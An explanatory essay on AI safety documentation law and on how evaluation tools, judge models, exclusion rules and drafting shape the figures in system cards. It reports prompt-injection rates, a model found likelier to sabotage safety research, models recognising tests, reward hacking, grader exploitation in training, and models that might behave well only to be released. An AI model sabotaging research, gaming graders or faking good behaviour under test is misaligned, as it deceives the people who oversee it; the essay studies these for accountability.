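# Who Should Control the Tools That Produce AI Safety Documentation

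## What AI safety documentation is and who produces it

AI safety documentation is the set of documents that show regulators, customers and the public how an AI system was tested and what risks the tests found. The companies that build the systems write most of it. They began doing so voluntarily, but California made part of it compulsory in January 2026, and New York and Illinois will follow in January 2027. Documentation tools are software that runs tests, scores them, or turns the results into text and tables. Nearly every figure in the documents comes from such a tool, so whoever controls the tool has some power over what readers learn.

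### One document and its readers

A typical example is OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card*, which the company published on 3 September 2026, the day it released the model. A system card is a developer's published report on a model's capabilities, tests and safeguards. This one includes how well Astra resists jailbreaks (prompts written to get round its refusals), how it behaves when a restriction blocks its task, and whether it can hide its reasoning from the software that monitors it. OpenAI reports that Astra is harder to monitor than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and is the company's first model to reach the "Critical" level of cyber capability in OpenAI's own risk framework.

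Readers use a card like this to make different decisions. A business that wants Astra to handle its email would look at the results on prompt injection, which means hiding instructions in a message or web page to hijack an AI agent. The estimated chance that an attacker succeeds at least once in 15 attempts fell from 27.0% for Sol to 8.5% for Astra. Whether 8.5% is tolerable depends on what the agent can access. A state attorney general can check the same card for misleading statements about catastrophic risk, and sue. Outside researchers use cards to compare developers. *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, from the Norwegian laboratory Simula, compares one Anthropic card with four earlier ones and with cards from OpenAI and Google. It concludes that outsiders could not reproduce several of the strongest benchmark results, partly because these depended on Anthropic's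 internal testing frameworks. Reading a card closely also takes a lot of work. A later Anthropic card is over 200 pages long, according to *Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1*, a review on the forum LessWrong.

A card can change after release. On 22 September OpenAI revised Astra's scores on HealthBench, a public test of answers to health questions, to correct what it called a "misconfiguration" in the earlier runs. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 has a similar changelog; two days after publication the company corrected several figures labeled with the wrong model's name. Logging such corrections is good practice, but a reader of OpenAI's first version could hardly have spotted the HealthBench error, because the card gives scores and not the raw log (the complete record of a test run, with every prompt, output, setting and error).

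### The main kinds of document and when the law requires them

Three US states have written AI laws that follow the same template: California's SB 53, archived in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025); New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*; and Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (Public Act 104-0538). All three cover "frontier models", which are trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations. Developers with over $500 million in annual revenue have heavier duties.

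These large developers must publish a risk framework that sets out how they will decide whether a model could contribute to a catastrophe and what they will do in response. The laws define a catastrophe as a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does over $1 billion of damage. Each company writes its own thresholds, but it violates the law if it doesn't follow its framework.

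Frontier developers must publish a transparency report for each new model, before or when they release it. Smaller developers need only give basics such as the release date, supported languages and intended uses. Large ones must add summaries of their catastrophic-risk assessments, the results, and the extent to which outside evaluators took part. All three laws let a developer put this information in a system card, so a card like Astra's can serve as the statutory report. The regulator does not approve the report before release. Committee staff in the California State Assembly described SB 53 as taking "a very light-touch approach" that uses transparency to hold developers to account.

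Large developers also send the state a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models, normally every three months. The three states exempt these summaries from public-records requests, so outside readers who might catch a mistake can't get them that way.

Only Illinois requires an audit report, as lawyers at Davis Wright Tremaine point out in *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). Each year a third party must state whether the developer has "substantially complied" with its framework and reporting duties, assess its internal controls, and describe the information used in the audit. Because the report is about compliance, an auditor could give a developer a clean report and still think its model dangerous, provided the developer had assessed and disclosed the danger as it had promised in its framework.

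Article 11 of the European Union's AI Act requires the provider of a "high-risk" system, such as one that screens job applicants, to draw up technical documentation before putting the system on the market. The contents, listed in Annex IV, include the testing procedures, the metrics, and test logs and reports that the responsible people have dated and signed. The provider keeps this file for the authorities and does not have to publish it. In 2026 the EU postponed the duties for high-risk systems, which had been due to take effect that August.

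| Law | Documents | Main recipients | Applies from |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | Framework, transparency report, internal-use summaries | Public; Office of Emergency Services | 1 January 2026 |
| New York RAISE Act | Framework, transparency report, internal-use summaries | Public; an office in the Department of Financial Services | 1 January 2027 |
| Illinois Public Act 104-0538 | Framework, transparency report, internal-use summaries, annual audit report | Public; the state emergency management agency; attorney general | 1 January 2027, but framework and audit from 1 January 2028 |
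| EU AI Act, Article 11 and Annex IV | Technical documentation of high-risk systems | Authorities, and certification bodies for some products | 2 December 2027 for the uses the Act lists, such as hiring; 2 August 2028 for AI inside regulated products |

The California date comes from Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025). New York has already opened registration for large developers, according to EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026). The Illinois text gives no 2028 date for the transparency report, so the report appears to be due from January 2027. But it must summarise assessments made under a framework that Illinois does not require until a year later. This may matter little in practice, since California already requires the framework.

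More important for the evidence, almost everything the three states ask large developers to disclose about their test results is a summary. Illinois also requires the summaries in the transparency report to be machine-readable, "to facilitate verification of model claims". That will make it easier to compare companies or notice that a number has changed between versions, but it will not let anyone recover a test run that the developer left out. The EU's file is more detailed on this point because it includes logs, though far fewer people will see it.

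In New York and Illinois, a large developer can face a penalty of up to $1 million for a materially misleading statement about catastrophic risk, and up to $3 million for later violations. But the ban does not cover statements made in good faith that were reasonable in the circumstances. A developer that published a wrong figure because of a software error would probably avoid a penalty, at least the first time.

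### Five roles, and organisations that hold several

Five kinds of organisation take part in producing and using these documents.

- The developer builds the model and answers for it in law.
- The software vendor sells or licenses documentation tools.
- The evaluator tests models and reports what it measured.
- The auditor checks a developer's claims or compliance from outside and gives a conclusion that others may rely on.
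- The regulator receives documents and enforces the rules.

One organisation can hold several of these roles. OpenAI develops Astra, evaluates it, and builds some of the evaluation tools, including GPT-Red, an automated system that attacks OpenAI's models to find weaknesses. Gray Swan, a company that develops automated attack tools, is also both toolmaker and evaluator. It created the benchmark behind the prompt-injection figures above and carried out the evaluation. The public reads its results in a document that OpenAI edits.

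Developers often publish outside evaluators' findings in their own documentation, and their choice of placement and headline can matter. The UK government's AI Security Institute tested Claude Mythos 5 before release, and Anthropic reported the findings in its system card. According to Simula, the institute found the model about seven times more likely than older versions to compromise safety research tasks, meaning that it worked against attempts to test its behaviour. The Simula researchers thought the card gave this finding too little prominence and put it under a reassuring headline, though nobody alleges that Anthropic altered the number.

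The label "third-party" doesn't establish how independent an assessor is. *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems* (Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues, 2026) uses it for an assessment by people outside the team that designs, develops and deploys the system, which, read literally, would include a colleague from another department. The paper also distinguishes audits from assurance. In its usage, audits look at outcomes after deployment and tend to be punitive, while assurance also examines the process and aims at improvement. The Illinois audit fits neither description well, because the law requires it but much of it concerns internal process.

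### What "control" of a tool can mean

Suppose someone claims that an evaluator "controls" a test. This could mean at least five things, and they come apart in practice.

Ownership of a tool is the right to change it and to decide who may use it. An owner can change how the tool scores for every user at once, including users who never look at the code.

Operating a tool means running it, which gives the operator only limited power. *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, a June 2026 article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, reports that independent testers could not fully evaluate Claude Fable 5 because it refused some prompts and Anthropic's system sent others to a weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8. Although the testers ran their own tests, Anthropic determined which model received their prompts. The question of what is being tested also arises whenever a company releases one model in several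 forms. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 covers two configurations of a single model with different safeguards, so a score means little unless the reader knows which configuration produced it.

Configuring a tool means choosing its settings, and here HealthBench gives an unusually clean example. The test tends to reward long answers, so OpenAI adjusts the scores for length:

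$$\text{adjusted score} = \text{raw score} - 2.99 \times \frac{\text{mean length in characters} - 2000}{500}$$

On raw scores, the older GPT-5.5 beats Astra, 58.4 to 56.9. But GPT-5.5's answers average 2,313 characters and Astra's 1,760, so adjusting for length lowers GPT-5.5's score by about 1.9 points and raises Astra's by about 1.4, putting Astra ahead, 58.3 to 56.5. The adjustment is defensible, because padding an answer can raise its score without helping the patient, and OpenAI publishes both sets of scores. If it had published only one, readers couldn't have known that the ranking depended on the length adjustment.

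An auditor can have access to data without holding it. Under the Illinois Act, the auditor must get access to all materials reasonably necessary for the audit. But the developer may require the auditor to read them on its premises, and may restrict copying and note-taking, where this protects trade secrets or security. An auditor under these restrictions can read a raw log but cannot take it away to recalculate anything.

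Payment is the least technical form of control. A company that pays for a tool or assessment usually picks the supplier and decides whether to hire it again. Illinois forbids tying the auditor's fee to the result, but the developer still chooses and may pay the auditor, an arrangement known as auditee-pays.

### Conflict of interest and independence

A conflict of interest exists when someone who has a duty to judge fairly also stands to gain or lose by the judgement, even if they have done nothing wrong. *Independent Evaluations*, a chapter of the 2024 report on AI accountability by NTIA, a US government agency for telecommunications and information policy, quotes a commenter who called letting developers certify their own software "a clear conflict of interest". The agency agreed that companies may go easier on themselves than outsiders would. But developers have better access to the relevant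 material, and in 2024 internal evaluations were more mature than independent ones, so the agency wanted both internal and independent evaluations, with the independent ones often starting from the company's own.

Self-review is a narrower problem, in which someone checks work that their own organisation or its software produced. It can arise even when no money is at stake. An auditor who built a scoring tool will tend to share the assumptions built into it, so they are likely to miss the same errors when checking its output that they missed when designing it, and finding one would also be embarrassing.

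Accountants distinguish independence in fact from independence in appearance. Independence in fact is a state of mind in which the auditor reaches conclusions without giving way to pressure or interest. An auditor is independent in appearance if an informed outsider would reasonably believe them to be, given their fees, shareholdings and other ties. Since nobody can inspect a state of mind, rules mostly address appearances, as the Illinois ban on financial interests between developer and auditor does.

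An auditor may be independent of a developer, in fact and in appearance, and still depend on evidence made by the developer's software. An Illinois auditor in 2028 might have no stake in the developer, a fixed fee and a sceptical temperament, but still have to judge whether the developer assessed its model as promised by reading the results of tests that the developer's software ran, scored and summarised. If a setting in that software discards failed runs, the results will still look complete. Giving the tool to a vendor would bring in another company with customers to please, and giving it to the auditor would have the auditor reviewing its own work. The question is therefore who should own, operate, configure and pay for these tools, and who should hold their data, if people outside the developer are to have good reason to believe the documents.

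## How raw evaluation data becomes a regulatory document

A raw log can contain thousands of conversations, but a regulator may see only a few percentages and paragraphs drawn from it. Whoever controls the documentation tool makes choices at every step in between. Many of these choices have several defensible options, so the controller can change the published figures substantially without falsifying anything.

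| Step | Goes in | Comes out | What the controller sets | Could a reader detect the choice? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing tests | Risks to assess | List of prompts or scenarios | Which risks, and how many tests of each | Only if the list is public |
| Setting up the model | A version of the model | A configured system | Standing instructions, safeguards, reasoning mode | Yes, if the document gives the configuration |
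| Running tests | Tests and configured system | Raw log | Number of attempts, length of conversations, help for the tester | Partly |
| Handling errors and time-outs | Log with failed runs | Log of runs that count | Time limit, and whether to retry, drop or score failures | Rarely |
| Scoring | Transcripts | A score for each | Judge model, definition of harm, cutoff | The judge's name, perhaps, but not its mistakes |
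| Aggregating | Scores | Rates and averages | Unit, denominator, weights | Only if the document defines the rate |
| Selecting | All results | Results to publish | What to print and what to put first | Only if the full list of measures is public |
| Mapping to legal clauses | Selected results | Answers to legal requirements | Which result answers which clause | Sometimes, by reading the law alongside |
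| Drafting | Results and a template | Text | Template, wording, writing model | Empty sections yes, missing facts no |
| Redacting | Draft | Public text | What counts as sensitive | Only if the cuts leave a mark |
| Versioning | Public text and corrections | Dated editions | Which changes to log | Yes, with a changelog or an old copy |

### From a scenario to a raw log

Petri is an open-source tool that runs and scores tests automatically. Anthropic released it in October 2025 with a trial on 14 models. The company has used it to assess every Claude model since Sonnet 4.5 and has now handed Petri's development to Meridian Labs, a nonprofit.

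Petri uses three AI models: an auditor, a judge, and the target being tested. A person first writes a seed instruction, a short description of a situation, such as a user in a manic episode who might prompt the model to flatter them. The auditor model expands this into a full scene. It writes the target's standing instructions, plays the user, and makes up the results of any software tools that the target calls. If the target resists, the auditor model can rewind the conversation and try something else. The judge model then reads the transcript and scores it from 1 to 10 on dimensions such as sycophancy, citing the messages that justify each score. Meridian Labs' *Inspect Petri*, the tool's documentation, lists 38 dimensions and more than 170 seeds. Despite its name, the auditor model is testing software and has nothing to do with the outside auditors that Illinois will require.

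The choice of seeds strongly affects the average score. Suppose a model scores 10, the worst mark, on 10 seeds that tempt it to deceive, and 1 on 90 others. Its average for deception is 1.9. Adding 100 unrelated seeds, on which it also scores 1, lowers the average to 1.45, though the model hasn't changed. *Petri 2.0* (2026), Anthropic's account of the tool's second version, calls the frequency of relevant seeds "largely arbitrary" and treats the scores as meaningful mainly for comparing models. Anyone can inspect Petri's built-in seeds, but a controller can also write private ones.

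Developers drop tests as well as add them. In its May 2026 system card for Claude Opus 4.8, Anthropic explains that it retired a set of harder harmful requests because recent models scored close to the maximum. That is sensible because a test that every model passes yields almost no information. But readers can notice an unexplained removal only if earlier documents included the test.

The Opus 4.8 card also has good evidence that the model's setup changes results, and that no setting gives the best results every time. Anthropic tested the model against prompt injection with extended thinking (written reasoning before the answer) on and off. In coding tasks, a single attack succeeded 7.0% of the time with thinking and 17.4% without. In browser tasks the order reversed, and 31.5% of attempts succeeded with thinking and 17.8% without. When Anthropic added the safeguards it uses in its products,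 the browser figures fell to 0.5% and zero.

Petri's own settings also affect the results. By default, a conversation lasts up to 30 turns and the auditor model may rewind it. A realism filter, which makes the auditor model rewrite implausible messages, is off by default. Leaving it off could make models look safer than they are, because a model that recognises a test may behave better. When Anthropic combined the filter with more realistic seeds, signs that Claude models recognised the test fell by a median of 47%, but rates of misbehaviour stayed about the same for most of the ten models in the experiment. Several models took fewer drastic steps on their own initiative, apparently because the realistic scenarios hid the temptation too well for them to notice. So it isn't clear whether leaving the filter off raises or lowers the scores.

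What the auditor model knows can matter much more. In *Audit tools of the trade*, Slater, Lundqvist and colleagues (2026) used Petri to look for reward hacking, which in their tests meant that a coding agent used an unintended workaround on an impossible task. They varied the auditor's background material and left the target models unchanged. Giving the auditor transcripts of the target's behaviour on a related benchmark raised the average score for one pair of models from 1.7 to 6.1. The benchmark's abstract alone produced most of that increase. Giving the auditor an open-source codebase that other researchers had used to make scenarios more realistic lowered another pair's score from 4.8 to 1.3. The samples were small, at about 20 runs per condition, and the researchers found no consistent effect on sycophancy or on compliance with harmful instructions. Still, a published score of 1.7 would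 look like a fact about the target model, and readers couldn't tell that different background material for the auditor would have raised it to 6.1.

Some runs fail, and the tool needs a rule for handling them. In one of Slater and colleagues' runs, the auditor model wrote its commands as ordinary text, so the judges had no audit to review. The run received the lowest score, which on Petri's scale means no bad behaviour. Two other transcripts were too long for one of the judges, so the researchers excluded them. In the tests of harmful compliance, safeguards blocked GPT-5.6 Sol from acting as the auditor model in two of the three conditions, so the researchers excluded every pair that used it from the analysis. They disclosed all of this, but a tool that applied the same rules without disclosing them would report a failed audit as a finding of no bad behaviour.

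### From transcripts to scores

Someone must also decide which outputs count as harmful. In *What Counts as Attack Success?*, Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues (2026) applied eight scoring methods to the same 1,040 answers, which two of Meta's Llama models gave under one kind of attack. The methods were a search for refusal phrases, three classifiers, and four different prompts for a judge model. For the 520 answers from Llama-3, the attack success rate ranged from 1.9% to 7.7% depending on the method, while a human scorer put it at 5.0%. Llama-3 looked safer than Llama-2 under one classifier, though that difference could be chance, and less safe under another.

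The cutoff matters even when the judge stays the same. On one judge's five-point scale, counting every score of 3 or more as harmful gave a rate of 4.6%, and counting only the maximum gave 1.3%. The disagreement in this study was partly about what harm is, for example whether an obviously absurd fake news story counts, and partly due to errors, as when OpenAI's moderation classifier flagged refusals because they mentioned bombs. Of 76 papers that Wan and colleagues reviewed, 23 gave no definition of harm and five developed their own.

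Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, give a formula for how a judge's mistakes carry through to the result. Let α be the true rate of harmful outputs, TPR the share of harmful outputs that the judge catches, and FPR the share of harmless outputs that it wrongly flags. The average reported rate is then

$$\text{reported rate} = \text{TPR} \times \alpha + \text{FPR} \times (1 - \alpha)$$

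When harm is rare, even a small false-alarm rate has a large effect on the reported harm rate. If 3% of outputs are harmful, a judge that catches 90% of them and wrongly flags 2% of the rest will report a rate of about 4.6%, and roughly two-fifths of the flagged outputs will be false alarms.

The same formula shows how a judge can favour one developer's model without anyone intending it. In an example from Chouldechova and colleagues, attacks succeed half the time against each of two models, and the judge is right 80% of the time on both. Yet the reported success rates are 60% and 46%, because the judge raises more false alarms on the first model and misses more harm from the second. A document that states only the judge's overall accuracy would hide this difference in errors.

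Anthropic found a similar problem in its own scoring. For the Opus 4.8 card, it replaced Claude Sonnet 4 with Claude Opus 4.6 as the judge model for harmful requests. Sonnet 4 tended to give extreme scores, so it may have rated moderate violations as harmless. Anthropic disclosed the change and warned that its new figures for older models might differ from those in earlier cards.

Judge models can still be quite consistent. In *A Benchmark for Evaluating Outcome-Driven Constraint Violations in Autonomous AI Agents* (2025), at least three of four judges agreed in 96.5% of cases on whether a run was misaligned. Letting models judge their own runs would have changed only 6 of 318 verdicts. Slater and colleagues found more moderate agreement on Petri's behaviour scores, between 0.63 and 0.75 on a scale where 1 is perfect. Because agreement varies, a reader needs the figure for the particular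 test, though it won't reveal errors that all the judges share.

### One test, several accurate rates

Suppose a developer runs 100 harmful prompts 10 times each, producing 1,000 outputs. The judge model marks 50 outputs, from 25 different prompts, as harmful. Under a stricter definition, only 30 of those outputs count as harmful. The log lists 100 runs as incomplete, and 10 of the 30 harmful outputs came from those runs.

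| Question | Calculation | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| How often does an attempt produce harmful output? | 50 of 1,000 attempts | 5% |
| How many prompts work at least once in 10 attempts? | 25 of 100 prompts | 25% |
| How often does an attempt meet the stricter definition? | 30 of 1,000 attempts | 3% |
| How often does a completed attempt meet the stricter definition? | 20 of 900 attempts | 2.2% |

Every rate is accurate under its own definition, and the highest is more than ten times the lowest.

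The 5% and the 25% describe the same outputs. The lower figure suits someone who wants to know what happens on a single try, and the higher one suits someone worried about an attacker who will keep trying. Confusing the two can produce bad conclusions. Chouldechova and colleagues describe a published comparison in which one attack scored 89% and another 31%. The first attack had 392 answers per prompt from which to pick the best, and the second had one. With 392 tries, a prompt that works just 1% of the time will succeed at least once with a probability of 98%:

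$$1 - (1 - 0.01)^{392} \approx 0.98$$

Anthropic avoids this confusion in its browser tests of Opus 4.8 by reporting both rates. Without safeguards and with thinking on, 31.5% of attack attempts succeeded, but at least one succeeded in 62.8% of scenarios. Anthropic also states that the denominator includes only the malicious instructions that the model viewed.

The stricter definition might count only outputs with usable instructions, not vague ones. That could be right for a report on weapons but wrong for one on a chatbot that children use. Readers also couldn't tell from the published 3% how many prompts produced the 30 remaining outputs. It could be as few as 5 or as many as 25, so the rate per prompt could be anywhere from 5% to 25%.

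Dropping the incomplete runs is harder to defend. An incomplete run can still contain harmful text, for instance if the model had written most of an answer when it reached the time limit. The 100 incomplete runs contain 10 of the 30 harmful outputs, so dropping them lowers the reported rate. If runs had failed to finish at random, they would contain about 3, and dropping them would leave the rate at 3%. The difference is possibly because detailed harmful answers are long, and long answers reach the time limit more often. The developer could also score every incomplete run as harmless, as happened to the empty Petri run, and report 20 in 1,000, or 2.0%, or score every one as harmful and report 120 in 1,000, or 12%. The most informative choice would be to report 30 in 1,000 and say that 100 runs didn't finish.

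It also matters when the developer chooses the rule. Before scoring, the developer can't know which way a rule will move the result. A developer who waits until afterwards can try several rules and keep the one that gives the best result, and the finished document will look the same as if the rule had been chosen first.

Calculating the margin of error also involves a choice. If the tool treats all 1,000 attempts as independent, the 5% has a margin of about 1.4 percentage points either way. But ten attempts at the same prompt produce similar results. If each of the 25 successful prompts worked exactly twice, calculating by prompt widens the margin to about 1.7 points, and it grows further if a few prompts account for most of the harmful responses. In the Petri experiment in *Alignment Forecasting* (2026), the 1,500 audits per condition came from 15 types of failure with 100 seeds each. Scores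 clustered by type, so treating the audits as independent would have given the wrong margin.

A reader who has only the 2.2% can't recover any of the other rates. Chouldechova and colleagues found the same problem in published research, where authors often defined success ambiguously and left the calculation out of their code. They concluded that correcting such figures afterwards is often infeasible without very detailed logs.

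### From scores to text

A single test run can produce far more results than anyone will publish. For Petri 2.0, Anthropic ran 181 seeds with two auditor models and gave each transcript to three judges, producing 1,086 scores for each target model. The Opus 4.8 card includes six measures from a later Petri run by Meridian Labs and the UK AI Security Institute. Because Petri's list of dimensions is public, a reader can see which ones the card omits and ask about them, whereas a reader wouldn't know what to ask for if the tool were private.

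The controller then matches results to legal requirements, deciding, for example, which tests belong in the summary of catastrophic-risk assessments. A prompt-injection result might belong there if a hijacked agent could reach critical infrastructure. If the tool's template puts that result under "product security" instead, the developer may leave it out of the statutory summary.

Developers also have to match results to the thresholds in their own frameworks, which they can rewrite. Anthropic recently reworded its threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons. The old wording covered models that could "significantly help" attackers such as moderately resourced teams with expert backing. The new wording covers models that can "functionally substitute" for scarce human expertise. To an outsider, this reads like a higher bar. Anthropic calls it a clarification and believes its past arguments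 for why a model fell short would hold under both versions. It printed the two side by side in the Opus 4.8 card, so readers can at least judge for themselves.

Language models can now draft much of the document. Earlier research focused on model cards, the short standard descriptions that Margaret Mitchell and colleagues proposed in 2019. By 2024 researchers had built CardGen, a system that wrote them from papers and code repositories. *Automatic Model Card Generation Using an LLM* (Toma, Grewal and Bezemer, 2026) tests a newer system's accuracy on 48 popular models. A jury of language models found no factual errors in 26 of the cards (54%) and usually one faulty section in each of the others. About 60% of the errors were mismatches with the cited source, such as a wrong dataset size, and about 23% were unsupported claims. The researchers didn't check the jury's verdicts by hand, so the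 true error rate could be higher or lower.

The omissions are more worrying for safety documentation. The caveats section was empty in 12 of the generated cards, compared with 3 of the human-written ones, and the performance measures section was empty in 15, compared with 7, though some other sections had fewer gaps. Even when Toma and colleagues told a model to move human-written cards into a standard template and keep everything, the median card lost 4.5% of its items. The model also added material that wasn't in the originals, and the researchers had to correct nearly a third of the sections on ethics and on intended users.

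Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *MetaGAI*, found a similar pattern with 2,541 sets of source documents. The best model invented almost nothing, but it left out 21% of the fields in the reference model cards. Across all the models, coverage was above 70% for straightforward topics such as model details and performance, and below 50% for ethical considerations and maintenance. Giving the best model more source material barely helped, so missing information wasn't the main cause. Zhang and colleagues tested mostly small models from 2025, and Toma and colleagues used Google's Gemini 2.0 for the rearranging, so a tool with a current model would probably do better. But a missing caveat is harder for readers to catch than a wrong number, which they can check against its source.

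Safety cases, which are more formal documents, have gaps too. A safety case is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026), which reviews 112 studies, found that many safety cases don't specify how independent, recent or reproducible their evidence is, or how it connects to their claims. A drafting tool can make such an argument read smoothly without supplying the missing connection. *LLMs as Judges* (2025) tested four language models as reviewers of assurance cases, a closely related kind of document, and concluded that a human must stay involved.

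Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview a near-final draft of the alignment section of the Opus 4.8 card, along with access to many of the company's internal Slack channels, and asked whether the draft misrepresented or left out anything important. The model found no false statements, but it did point out the lack of a test specifically for training-gaming, in which a model adapts its behaviour to whatever its training rewards. Anthropic agreed that better measurements would be desirable, and published the review. A reviewer with access to internal discussions can find omissions that no outside reader could, though here Anthropic chose the reviewer, its instructions and the channels it could read.

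The instructions to Mythos Preview also show what Anthropic wanted to keep out of the document: competitively sensitive information, details that could help people misuse the model, and claims the company couldn't yet support. These categories are reasonable, but the first could cover a lot. The exact setup of a test may be commercially valuable and also necessary for understanding the score. If the developer leaves it out without a redaction mark or note, readers won't know anything is missing.

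The document can still change after publication. Six days after releasing the Opus 4.8 card, Anthropic changed the description of a multi-agent test from "a 1M token limit" to "an unlimited token budget" (tokens are the units of text a model processes). The changelog entry doesn't correct the score, but it changes what the score means, because a system without a limit can do more work on each task.

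### Deliberate distortion, biased defaults and bugs

The 2.2% in the worked example could have been produced in several ways, and the regulator would receive the same document in each case. A manager might have seen the 3%, looked for an exclusion that would lower it, and found the incomplete runs, which would be deliberate distortion even though the arithmetic is correct. The tool might drop incomplete runs by default, with nobody at the developer having thought about the effect. Or a programming bug might have marked finished runs as incomplete.

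To tell a deliberate choice from a default or a bug, an investigator needs the history of the tool's settings as well as the raw log. A change to the exclusion rule just after the scores came in would suggest intent, while a rule that had applied to every model for two years would look like a default. If the code didn't do what its documentation describes, the likely explanation would be a bug, although someone could have introduced it on purpose.

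Anthropic's old judge model is an example of a biased default. It tended to give extreme scores, which may have made several generations of models look slightly safer, but there is no sign that anyone chose it for that reason. The empty Petri run combined a malfunction with a default, because the auditor model's formatting error distorted the results only when the judging step gave the empty run a good score. The people responsible disclosed both problems themselves.

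Bugs are probably the easiest to find, because there is a correct behaviour to compare them with. In *Who Guards the Benchmarks?* (2026), an automated audit of the BIXBench benchmark exactly matched 20 of 24 problems that experts had already identified. But the remaining bugs may still favour the developer, because a team has good reason to look for a mistake when a result is surprisingly bad, but may publish a good result without looking for one.

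Defaults are harder to deal with, because each can be defensible on its own and one setting can affect every customer of a tool. They may also go unpunished, because the good-faith exemption in New York and Illinois would probably protect a company that relied on a standard setting. Even a developer that deliberately chose the 2.2% figure could argue that it is true. The state would need the raw log and the settings history to show that the figure was misleading, and none of the three state laws requires developers to file them.

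## When the AI developer controls the tool

AI developers run most of the tests reported in their system cards, usually with software they own or configure. They have good reasons for this, including advantages that no outside organisation could match. But they also see each score before anyone else, and can act on it before the public learns that the test took place.

### The case for developer control

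A developer can test versions of a model that few other people should have. When Anthropic assessed Claude Opus 4.6, which it released in February 2026, it tested snapshots from several points in training. Some were "helpful-only" versions without the usual safety training. These show what the model could do for someone who got past its refusals, so giving outsiders access to them is risky. Some snapshots did better on chemical and biological tests and others on hacking or autonomy, and Anthropic counted the best score any of them achieved. An evaluator who tested only the released model could have underestimated the danger.

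Access to a model's internals can matter even more. While training Claude Opus 4.8, Anthropic looked for signs that the model was thinking about how its work would be graded. In about 0.1% of training episodes, the model's written reasoning included speculation about satisfying the grader in ways that departed from the purpose of the task. Anthropic also decoded some of the model's activations, the numbers a network computes while producing an answer, and found awareness of grading in about 5% of the episodes it sampled and signs of exploiting that awareness in about 0.5%. The method is preliminary, and Anthropic considers some of the 0.5% benign. But an evaluator who could only send prompts and read the replies could not have obtained the higher figures.

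Developers also tend to know how to get the best performance from their own models. In one automated test of Opus 4.6, an experimental scaffold (software that lets a model use tools and work through a long task) more than doubled the result from Anthropic's standard scaffold. A tester without that knowledge might have mistaken the lower result for the model's limit and published it.

Speed is a weaker argument for developer control, because the developer sets the release schedule. In *Claude Opus 4.6* (2026), a review of the model's system card, Zvi Mowshowitz complained that Anthropic was releasing a new model every month or two and giving outside testers only days. An in-house team can keep up with that pace more easily, but outsiders' lack of time isn't a good reason to do without them when the developer caused it.

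The developer does not always have the most expertise. Anthropic admits that it has a limited understanding of who might attempt a chemical or biological attack and what help they would need, partly because it lacks access to restricted information. A government evaluator may know more about these threats.

These are mostly arguments for letting the developer operate the tests. Someone else could still set the scoring rules, keep a copy of the raw log (which would need very careful storage if it covered weapons tests), or decide which results to publish, without reducing the developer's access. Anthropic separates some of these jobs inside the company. Some teams test for dangerous capabilities and write a report, and another team critiques it. The chief executive and the officer responsible for the company's risk framework then make the final decision. This probably catches mistakes, but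 everyone involved works for the company that wants to release the model.

### How the conflict works

When a model does badly on a safety test, its developer can retrain the model, add a safeguard to the product, change the test, or publish the bad result. The tests are largely meant to prompt retraining, and changing a test is right if the test is broken. But readers usually see only the final figure, which will look better after any of the first three responses, so they can't tell whether the model became safer or the test became easier.

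A developer can change a test responsibly. When Anthropic introduced a new set of conversations about election integrity for Claude Opus 5, it also reported how the older Opus 4.8 did on them, so readers could compare the two models on the same test.

Developers don't always report their most favorable score. On MCP-Atlas, which measures how well models use software tools, Anthropic's Opus 4.6 scored 62.7% at its "high" effort setting and 59.5% at "max". OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 60.6%, so the setting determined which company's model scored higher. Anthropic used the max setting throughout its table, printing the lower score there and the higher one in a footnote.

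The conflict is harder to manage when a model reaches a limit the developer set. Anthropic's framework imposes extra duties once a model could fully automate the work of an entry-level, remote-only researcher at the company. Anthropic had chosen benchmark scores below which it could easily rule out that ability, and Opus 4.6 roughly reached them. The company then relied mainly on qualitative impressions and a survey of 16 employees. None of the 16 thought the model could do the whole job with current or near-future tooling, though some felt it might already be close with a powerful enough scaffold. Anthropic concluded that Opus 4.6 had not crossed the threshold.

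That conclusion may well be correct, since the benchmarks covered short tasks and the job involves long ones. Even so, Anthropic wrote the threshold, built the tests, turned to other evidence when the tests became inconclusive, and got much of that evidence from its own staff. It did reduce the stakes by committing to report on the model's sabotage risk to the standard that would have applied if the model had crossed the threshold.

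Safety figures can be as hard to reproduce as the benchmark results that Simula examined. When Anthropic released Opus 4.8, it advertised a fourfold reduction in unnoticed defects. *Claude Opus 4.8*, an article in the French trade publication ActuIA, pointed out that the figure came from Anthropic's alignment team and that nobody outside the company can rerun the test. A business choosing between suppliers has to either trust the figure or ignore it.

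### Testing until the model passes

The pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist raised a more fundamental objection in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* after reading Anthropic's 2025 system card for Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4. The developer tests a snapshot of the model, uses the results to guide further training, and runs the same tests on the next snapshot. If it stops only when a snapshot passes enough of them, the released model is guaranteed to pass, so a pass is poor evidence that the model is safe.

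nostalgebraist described two kinds of unsafe model that would get through. One recognises that it is in a test and behaves well so that the company will release it. The other has in effect memorised the test cases and may behave badly in situations that they don't cover. The released snapshot could also simply be the first lucky one.

Some invented numbers show how much evidence the repetition can destroy. Suppose that a sound model passes a test 95% of the time and a flawed one passes 20% of the time. A pass on the first try favours soundness by almost five to one. Now let the developer retrain and retest up to ten times, and assume that retraining a flawed model never removes the flaw and only gives it another chance to pass by luck. The probability that it passes at least once is

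$$1 - (1 - 0.20)^{10} \approx 0.89$$

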